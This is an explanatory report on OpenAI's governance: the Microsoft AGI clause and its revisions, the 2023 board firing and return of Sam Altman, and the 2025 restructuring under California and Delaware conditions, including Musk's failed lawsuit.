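In late 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft were renegotiating Microsoft's equity stake, its role as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its 20% share of OpenAI's revenue, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*. Both were reportedly considering dropping the AGI clause. By June 2025 OpenAI was refusing to drop it.

OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early, since a declaration could free it from the licence and the payments. Microsoft had a reason to deny that AGI had arrived. Their chief executives' public views, though perhaps sincere, matched these interests. Altman suggested that AGI was close, while Nadella dismissed such claims as benchmark hacking and proposed a far more demanding test, 10% annual growth in the world economy.

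Windows Central mentions claims that OpenAI was considering declaring AGI prematurely, based on an AI coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. This plan makes little sense under a strict profit test, since a coding agent was unlikely to earn $100 billion soon. The contract may have given the board more discretion than the leaked definition suggests, or the threat may have been a bluff. Still, Microsoft was reportedly worried about an early declaration.

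OpenAI could threaten to cut Microsoft off from future technology, but it needed Microsoft's approval to restructure. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, an October 2025 article, says OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it did not complete the restructuring by the end of the year. Microsoft could therefore threaten OpenAI's funding within months. The companies reached a tentative agreement in September and a final one on 28 October.

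### The October 2025 revision

The new agreement took the final decision on AGI away from OpenAI's board. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) did not name the panel's members or say who would appoint them or what evidence they would need. The panel could block an early claim, but it could not act until OpenAI made a declaration.

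The larger change was that Microsoft's rights now covered models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, so it could go on selling AGI for years after the panel confirmed its arrival. This ended the main protection the clause had offered since 2019.

OpenAI kept a smaller protection. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. The same limit applied to models that OpenAI built only for research or for its own use, so OpenAI could have kept an unreleased AGI from Microsoft after verification. But Microsoft would keep its rights to other material, including model architecture, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code for running models.

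Verification would also have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, so the panel's decision would still have been worth a lot of money. If OpenAI earned $50 billion a year, a 20% share would be $10 billion, and verifying AGI at the start of 2027 instead of the end of 2030 would have saved OpenAI about $40 billion. Both companies would have had good reason to fight over the experts' appointment, instructions and verdict, however independent the experts were.

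### What the April 2026 agreement removed

The revised terms lasted six months. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI, and Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement to reassure people that their own agreement still stood. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 27 February that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same.

But Microsoft was concerned that OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud might breach their contract. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which relies on reporting by The Information, that plan prompted a new round of talks, with Altman and Nadella negotiating personally. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) each published the same five terms. They compare with the October agreement as follows:

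| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until verification or through 2030 | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
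| Where OpenAI can sell its products | Azure, Microsoft's cloud, is exclusive for some of them until AGI | Any cloud |

Under the revenue term, OpenAI's payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which removes the condition that they stop at AGI. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, and Willison both read the phrase that way, and Willison called the AGI clause dead.

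That conclusion is probably right, though neither company mentioned AGI or the panel in April. They also did not say what had happened to the rights over research methods, so the panel could in principle still exist for that purpose. In the other terms they disclosed, fixed dates and a payment cap had replaced AGI. The Information later reported that the cap was $38 billion, according to GeekWire. At a 20% share, OpenAI would reach it after $190 billion of revenue.

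OpenAI's claim about AGI at the Astra launch in September 2026 therefore had no effect on the revenue payments or on Microsoft's licence to the model. The same claim a year earlier could have started a dispute over billions of dollars.

### Why the trigger caused trouble

Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, an analysis from early 2026, compares the clause with catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds receive regular payments but risk losing money after a rare disaster. Some early contracts were vague about which losses counted, and one dispute over a 2008 hurricane lasted five years. Issuers have since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Buyers of drug companies similarly promise extra money if a regulator approves a treatment by a set date.

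There is no standard measure of AGI. The Charter's definition leaves open how much work counts as "most" and how to value it. It also leaves unclear whether a system has to do the work in practice or only be capable of it. If the law or ethical concerns keep AI out of hospitals, for example, its ability to do hospital work may never show up in economic data.

Microsoft and OpenAI tried to fix the clause in two ways, with a profit figure and an expert panel. The profit figure would have been easier to measure, but it had little to do with dangerous capabilities. The panel could have considered those capabilities directly, but it would still have had to interpret the disputed term "AGI". Drug regulators are more convincing judges because they decide on approvals for their own reasons, under published rules, and would do so even if no company's payment depended on the result, whereas the panel's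 only known task was to settle this question for the two companies.

The vague definition of AGI was a bigger problem because so many rights depended on a single yes-or-no decision, and each company could gain a great deal by stretching the definition. The Windfall Clause's profit brackets avoid much of this problem, since a small disagreement about profits changes the payment only slightly. An AI contract could similarly withdraw a partner's rights in stages, as systems passed specific published tests. The tests would need regular replacement, and the companies would argue about that too, but each argument would involve much less money.

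OpenAI seems to have learned from the experience not to make deals that end when AGI arrives. Altman told CNBC that the company no longer made them because AGI was a "near-term thing". Yet part of Amazon's investment reportedly depended on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI.

### What OpenAI got for giving it up

There is a good case that the clause served OpenAI well. When Microsoft gave OpenAI $1 billion in 2019, it accepted a limit that, in The Decoder's account, "everyone laughed at". Six years later, Microsoft was worried enough about that limit that it became a major sticking point. In the October 2025 deal, Microsoft supported the restructuring and gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts. The deal also let OpenAI develop some products with other companies and release some models for anyone to download. According to Fortune (2025), it lifted long-standing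 restrictions on raising capital. In April 2026 OpenAI gained the right to sell on any cloud and a cap on its payments to Microsoft.

On this view, the vagueness was useful to OpenAI because the company could threaten to declare AGI while it was still losing money. A trigger of $100 billion in audited profits would not have given it a credible threat.

It is hard to tell how much of this the clause achieved. Microsoft also wanted a large stake in a fast-growing company and a longer licence, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. By April 2026 Amazon's money gave OpenAI a separate source of bargaining power. OpenAI also gave up its 20% share of what Microsoft earned from selling OpenAI's models on Azure in that round of negotiations.

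The concessions also mostly benefited OpenAI as a business, by making it easier to raise money, find customers and buy computing power. That may increase the value of the nonprofit's shares, but none of the concessions restored the nonprofit's right to keep AGI away from Microsoft. OpenAI had presented that right to the public as a safeguard, and used it to get better commercial terms.

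## The nonprofit board's attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive in 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to decide when AGI had arrived, whether to help a rival and how much investors could earn. It could also dismiss the chief executive, and on Friday 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving.

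### The board's power on paper

The board governed the charity, OpenAI, Inc., and through it the for-profit company. Its directors owed their duties to the charity's purpose, and investors and employees had accepted this in writing. Even Microsoft had no board seat and no vote on who ran the company.

David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, told the jury in 2026 that a nonprofit's board oversees its managers rather than doing their work, The Mendocino Voice reported. He said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among the board's most important duties, and that it may fire a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

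The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Dismissing Altman required a majority of four, so if he and Brockman were opposed, all the others had to agree.

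In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had not thought it feasible until several directors left in quick succession and the remaining majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The board had the legal power to remove Altman throughout, but its ability to use that power depended on who happened to be a director at the time.

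### How the directors reached their decision

Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her, according to Fortune (2026). After further talks, the independent directors asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

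The directors had some reason to hurry, because they would have lost their majority against Altman if an ally of his had taken Toner's seat. In October she had published a paper that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Toner later said that Altman responded by lying to other directors to push her off the board. Sutskever thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to write, and at one point supported removing her. He, however, attributed the board's haste to its inexperience.

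### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, the four directors voted unanimously to dismiss Altman. In its announcement, the board wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job (OpenAI (2023), *OpenAI announces leadership transition*). It gave no examples. The board made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. It expected Brockman to stay as president, but he resigned that day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

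Nobody had warned Microsoft's Satya Nadella. He testified in 2026 that a director should have called him beforehand because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and strategic partner. He called the affair "amateur city, as far as I was concerned" (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

The American Bazaar reported that by Saturday 18 November, within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and a large part of OpenAI's staff. The same day, OpenAI's directors held brief, unsuccessful merger talks with Anthropic.

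On Sunday 19 November, Altman met the board at OpenAI's headquarters. Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace him, was trying to bring him back. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

On Monday 20 November, after Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would run its new subsidiary, OpenAI's employees began signing an open letter. They threatened to join the subsidiary "imminently" unless every director resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, and Altman and Brockman returned. They suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd for the two seats, according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. They also wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI.

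Early reports said that more than 500 of about 700 employees had signed. By the end of the day the count was 747 of 770 (97%), according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press saw a copy but could not confirm that all the signatures came from employees (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now publicly regretted it, also signed.

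On Tuesday 21 November, the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman, though neither regained his board seat at this stage. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair a new board with the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, and it would commission an independent review. Later that month, Altman wrote to staff that the company had not lost a single employee or customer. His message was published in Altman and Taylor's *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*.

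### The reasons for the dismissal

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary in its March 2024 announcement, *Review completed*, the firm found that the old board dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust between them, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The firm also found that the old board had explained its decision accurately in public and had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

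WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without notifying key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond to their concerns. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

This is the most thorough investigation of the episode, but OpenAI published only a summary. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, owed their board seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. The findings may still be right, and some favour the old directors. Taylor told reporters that those directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). But without the full report, outsiders cannot check how the firm distinguished a loss of trust from a concern about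 safety.

The distinction matters because Toner's account mixes the two. In a podcast interview in May 2024, six months after the dismissal, she said that Altman had withheld information for years and sometimes lied outright. She said the board learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Altman had also presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company, without telling the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. And she said he had several times given directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which left them unable to tell how well those processes worked.

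The ChatGPT example is the weakest of these. The forum post *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, which transcribes her remarks, also includes a sceptical reply that OpenAI staff had regarded ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview" and that its underlying model had been available to software developers for months. Failing to mention such a launch is less serious than misinforming directors about safety checks. PYMNTS reported that Taylor responded to the interview by citing WilmerHale's finding that safety was not the reason for the dismissal.

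At the 2026 trial, other witnesses supported the complaint about Altman's candour. McCauley said in a recorded deposition that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman told the court he disagreed with these assessments. The jury did not have to decide whom to believe, because it rejected Musk's suit as filed too late, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

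The evidence about safety is thinner. Sutskever's memo included an allegation that Altman had misrepresented a colleague's view on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed an internal safety review. In answer to a hypothetical question, Schizer testified that if Altman had released the model without a review and falsely said that none was required, no board should have tolerated it, even if the model turned out to be safe. Sutskever said in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He had relied on Murati and had not spoken to the colleague. Asked why he had not approached other people named in the memo, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

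Sutskever's testimony also calls for some caution. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI that he valued at about $7 billion during the trial, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. His criticism of the process helped OpenAI's case, although his accusations against Altman did not.

### Why the vote did not settle the matter

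The board could choose OpenAI's chief executive, but it could not make employees work for that person. An AI company needs skilled staff, computers and the right to use its models. Microsoft already supplied the computers and had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so once it offered jobs to the staff, it could have rebuilt much of OpenAI outside the nonprofit's control.

Nadella had similarly said of OpenAI in a podcast interview, "we are below them, above them and around them". He told the jury that he had been talking about technology, and that if OpenAI had imploded, Microsoft would still have had its stake in the AI under development. Altman had said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. There is no sign that Microsoft threatened to do so in November 2023. Its job offer was enough, because it made the employees' threat to leave believable.

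The employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell some of their shares to outside investors. After the board dismissed Altman, investors began pulling out of the sale and considered valuing the shares at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review's survey of AI law. The sale went ahead in February 2024, after Altman's return, and valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

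*Amoral Drift* uses the term "superstakeholders" for people who have a shareholder's interest in profit but, unlike most shareholders, can cripple the company by leaving. OpenAI had protected its board from investors, but then gave large financial stakes to the employees and the supplier it could not operate without.

This mechanism could have worked like a bank run. If most colleagues left, the shares of anyone who stayed would be nearly worthless, so each new signature gave the remaining staff more reason to sign. But it is hard to say how much the money mattered. The signatories complained about the directors' competence and the damage to the mission, and many clearly liked Altman. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his own equity when he changed sides. Fortune (2023) reported that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter, which suggests that investors, who had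 no vote of their own, saw the staff as their best route to influence.

The board made its position worse by explaining itself badly. It gave employees and investors only one sentence about candour to explain the removal of a popular and successful chief executive. Nadella said he couldn't get clear answers from the directors even in private, and suspected "jealousies". The directors had 52 pages of allegations, but releasing them would have exposed Murati as the main source just after they had put her in charge of the company. They had also failed to secure her support for keeping Altman out.

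The board's complaint made the removal harder to explain. The board was asking employees to risk the company because directors no longer trusted what Altman told them. This was serious, since a board can't supervise safety work on false information, but it gave employees no particular harm to prevent. If the board had been stopping a dangerous launch, they could have weighed the danger against losing Altman. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

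### Whether the device failed

Some observers think OpenAI's nonprofit control was tested in November 2023 and failed. The outcome supports this view, since the directors gave way within days when faced with losing nearly the whole staff, and most of them lost their seats. Lawfare refers to "the failure of the nonprofit board model at OpenAI", though it calls for better protection of the people who guard a company's mission rather than for abandoning internal governance.

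If the main threat comes from employees and suppliers, more protection from shareholders won't help. *Amoral Drift* considers paying staff in shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals. It also discusses low-interest loans that convert into shares if the company abandons its mission, which would dilute everyone else's holdings. But the share plan would give whoever measures safety great influence over pay, and a harm that appears in 20 years cannot reduce the number of shares that staff collect after three. As for the loans, few lenders would accept a low return for the sake of the mission.

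Others could reasonably answer that the device worked and the directors used it badly. The dismissal took legal effect at once, and even WilmerHale, working for the directors' successors, found that they had acted within their authority. Altman could not return until the board voted to take him back. The directors also won concessions in exchange for their votes. D'Angelo stayed on the board, although the employees had demanded that every director resign. Altman and Brockman returned without board seats, and OpenAI had to submit to a review. Most of the directors' mistakes seem avoidable. They could have interviewed the people named in the memo, hired outside lawyers to investigate, and prepared an explanation that Murati was willing to defend.

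But better preparation would have made secrecy harder. If the directors had consulted Microsoft and a dozen executives, Altman would probably have found out, and he might have won over one of the four directors voting to remove him. A fuller explanation might not have been enough. Even if it had persuaded half the signatories to stay, OpenAI could still have lost more than 370 people. Poor execution explains why the board lost so quickly, but a competent board might also have lost.

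A third view is that nobody has tested the board on its real purpose of putting the mission ahead of profit when the two conflict. The best evidence for this is WilmerHale's finding about safety. The directors did not order OpenAI to delay a product or turn down money, so the episode can't show how employees would respond to such an order. Some might have stayed to support it, especially those who joined OpenAI because they worried about AI.

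Toner's account weakens this argument, since she said that Altman had misinformed directors about safety processes. So does McCauley's testimony that the directors doubted they had meaningful oversight of the for-profit company at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". The directors were trying to restore the supervision that any later safety decision would depend on. The board's purpose may not, strictly, have been tested, but the pressures that defeated it would also be present in a safety dispute. Halting a profitable product would also have threatened the value of employees' shares, and Microsoft could have made the same offer to hire them.

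Even Sutskever, a director who believed the accusations, reversed himself under those pressures. He told the jury that he had voted to reinstate Altman because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called it "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). Directors whose duty is to a mission can fire a chief executive even when doing so badly damages the company, but they find it much harder to accept the company's destruction if they believe the mission depends on the company.

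### The board afterwards

OpenAI rebuilt the board in two steps:

| Date | Directors |
|---|---|
| Before the dismissal | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| November 2023 settlement | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo |
| March 2024 | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo, Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo |

Desmond-Hellmann had run the Gates Foundation, Seligman had been Sony's general counsel, and Simo was chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. They had much more experience of large organisations than the directors they replaced. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the new members lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

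Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, gained a non-voting observer seat on the board, so it would no longer learn of a decision like Altman's removal from a public announcement. It gave up the seat in July 2024. Jurors in 2026 saw texts in which Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, discussed candidates for the new board, even though the directors were supposed to supervise Altman independently of investors.

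In March 2024 OpenAI also announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a board committee on mission and strategy. The hotline addresses a weakness of the old board, whose directors had depended heavily on two executives for information. By May 2026 the nonprofit board had eight members, including Altman and Zico Kolter, who chaired its safety committee.

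The announced reforms left the board's power to dismiss the chief executive in place, but they did not reduce employees' financial stake in the company or OpenAI's need for outside computing power. Altman has a vote on the board again. By the spring of 2026, OpenAI was worth about ten times as much as when the employees sold their shares in February 2024.

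## OpenAI's restructuring and who can enforce its mission

After the 2023 crisis, OpenAI's nonprofit board still had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive and overrule the company's managers. A year later, OpenAI proposed removing nearly all of that power. It partly backed down and completed its restructuring in October 2025, but only after making written promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

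### Three versions of the plan

OpenAI's investors wanted a conventional company, and some could demand their money back if they didn't get one. After news of the restructuring plan came out, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Her office hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran his own investigation.

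OpenAI announced the first version of its restructuring plan in December 2024. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, pointed out that this would leave the nonprofit with only a minority shareholder's powers. The attorneys general would also have lost influence, because they supervise charities and the charity would no longer have controlled the company.

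The campaign published an open letter in April 2025. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, pressed California to intervene. Elon Musk was already suing to stop the conversion.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI may also have wanted to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit for that purpose. Such powers protect whoever controls the nonprofit's board from the other shareholders, which benefits a chief executive who gets on well with that board.

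The May announcement did not settle how much control the nonprofit would have. Campaigners wrote to the attorneys general again a week later. On 15 May, OpenAI (2025) sent Bonta its own letter answering a petition against the restructuring, in which it said it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". In September, after deaths that families linked to ChatGPT, Bonta and Jennings told OpenAI that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce it (reposted in Value the Markets' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*). OpenAI needed a decision not to object from both officials before the end of the year.

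OpenAI signed a memorandum with California on 27 October 2025. Delaware issued its statement of no objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the recapitalization. Not For Private Gain's comparison shows how much the final version recovered:

| | Structure before October 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directs the business | The nonprofit's board | The company's board | The company's board, which the nonprofit appoints |
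| Mission or profit | Mission first | At best, a balance between them | Mission alone on safety and security, a balance on everything else |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the nonprofit's safety and appointment powers |
| Attorneys general's oversight of the business | Broad | Almost none | Limited to the nonprofit's powers and the new conditions |

Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the December plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

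### What the attorneys general required

The California Department of Justice (2025) published its memorandum with OpenAI in full, and Delaware's conditions are nearly identical. The most important condition requires OpenAI's directors to decide "safety and security issues" on the mission alone, whereas an ordinary PBC's directors balance the mission against stockholders' interests. OpenAI had to put this rule in the company's certificate of incorporation.

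The rule depends heavily on what counts as a safety issue, which the certificate does not define. A decision about releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon surely qualifies. A defence contract or a lobbying campaign against regulation might not, and directors may weigh profit in any decision the rule doesn't cover. Directors could also follow the rule and still favour growth if they sincerely believed that the mission depended on OpenAI staying ahead. Ilya Sutskever reasoned similarly when he voted to bring Altman back in 2023.

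The nonprofit also keeps the Safety and Security Committee, a group of its directors that reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. The committee can order OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot join the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and see the information its directors receive.

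On paper, this is a strong veto, but outsiders can't check exactly what it covers because OpenAI hasn't published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. OpenAI would break the memorandum if it removed the committee's power to halt releases. For other material changes to the committee's authority, the nonprofit only has to give California advance notice.

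A majority of the company's directors must be independent. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, or have a relationship that could compromise their judgment, but the board itself decides who qualifies. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one nonprofit director besides Kolter had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties.

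The company must also give the nonprofit the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

California's power to monitor OpenAI comes from several smaller conditions:

- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- Its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year.
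- The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in its own special rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- The attorney general can hire experts to review those changes and send the nonprofit the bill.

The notice period gives California time to go to court, but it does not give the attorney general a veto.

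California also required the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, and Delaware announced that the company would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. OpenAI would therefore find it harder to quietly delete the Charter's stop-and-assist clause. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions", but Not For Private Gain notes that the clause would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation.

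The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes over the memorandum. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, so a more sympathetic attorney general could release OpenAI from it. Bonta also relied on the accuracy of what OpenAI told his office when he decided not to object, so he might be able to reopen the matter if OpenAI misled him.

### The stake, the warrant and the Class N share

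The OpenAI Foundation's stake of about 26% was worth about $130 billion at the recapitalization and close to $200 billion by September 2026. The foundation also has a warrant for more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold. The price would have to grow by about 17% a year to reach that target in 15 years.

The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of stock, Class N. As the only holder, the Foundation alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, issue more Class N stock or weaken the Class N rights. The Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board, as Bracy (2026) explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, written with Orson Aguilar for EyesOnOpenAI.

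Selling the stake would still weaken the Foundation's control, because stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote. If every ordinary share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the removal needs support from about 90% of the remaining shares. If the Foundation had sold its whole stake, the removal would need only 67% of the shares. Stockholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12-month period, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. Stockholders could therefore remove a director for putting the mission first, but they could not easily take over the board.

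The Foundation's special rights last only while it holds the Class N stock, and its board decides whether to give that stock up. The Foundation could also approve a sale of the company or an amendment that cuts back its rights. In each case, the main obstacle is the Foundation's consent, and almost everyone who would give it also sits on the company's board. This makes outside supervision by the attorneys general much more important.

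### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million. In August 2024 he filed a federal lawsuit claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman had broken a charitable trust created by his donations and had unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure unwound.

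The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations were not specific enough to create a charitable trust, and that he was attacking a competitor after failing to gain control of it.

The jury decided the case on the time limit. Musk had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust, so he had to show that a breach happened, or that he discovered one, after August 2021. He pointed to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company openly in 2019. Before the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to dismiss the case as late, because the two sides disputed facts that a jury should consider.

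On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so the judge did not have to follow it, but she accepted it immediately and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026)).

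Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact. Musk would have to overturn the finding on timing before any court could decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

The jurors stopped at the first question on their form, so they did not decide whether a charitable trust existed or whether anyone had breached it. They also heard little about AI safety, because the judge repeatedly kept that evidence out. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive" and said it confirmed that OpenAI was a mission-driven nonprofit, the Daily Journal reported, but the verdict does not support the second claim.

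### Who can still go to court

The attorneys general were not parties to Musk's case, so the verdict does not prevent them from suing. They have the clearest right to enforce OpenAI's mission. Under Delaware law, Jennings represents the beneficiaries of the nonprofit, whom her office describes as "all of humanity". Other people have narrower rights:

| Who | What they could sue over | Main obstacle |
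|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Broken restructuring promises, or nonprofit directors who neglect the mission | Limited resources, and a reason to settle |
| The OpenAI Foundation | The company's breach of its contracts or the Class N rights | Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board |
| An individual nonprofit director | Misuse of charitable assets | The director would be suing colleagues |
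| Stockholders who together hold 2% | Failure to balance profit with the public benefit | At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, 2% costs about $17 billion |
| Donors | Breach of a trust that their gift created | They must prove the trust existed and sue in time |
| Users, employees and the public | Ordinary wrongs such as fraud or injury, but not neglect of the mission | The directors owe them no duty they can enforce |

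The restructuring gave the nonprofit rights that are easy to explain to a judge, but the nonprofit must choose to enforce them. If it doesn't, the two state attorneys general are the only others with broad authority to enforce the mission.

### The first year

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) checked 20 of the conditions against public information. The campaign rated five as met and presumed that OpenAI had met another eight, since nothing suggested otherwise. It listed three as potentially broken: the mission-only rule on safety, the company's duty to support the nonprofit with staff and resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. It rated the other four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The campaign relied on so many presumptions because OpenAI has published little. For example, outsiders do not know whether the required meetings with the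 attorneys general took place.

On 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed a second nonprofit-only director, Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI. The other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also serve on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that critics published for the agreement's first anniversary in October, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent, and suggested that the appointment was a public relations move during an uproar over safety. That may explain the timing, but if OpenAI had only wanted a quiet director, it could have chosen someone much less likely to object. As a director, Christiano also has a right to information that outside critics lack.

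The overlap between the boards matters more for decisions such as whether to sue the company or give up the Class N stock than for the safety committee's decisions. The committee can act without a vote of all 11 directors, but in a full board vote, the other nine directors could outvote Christiano and Kolter.

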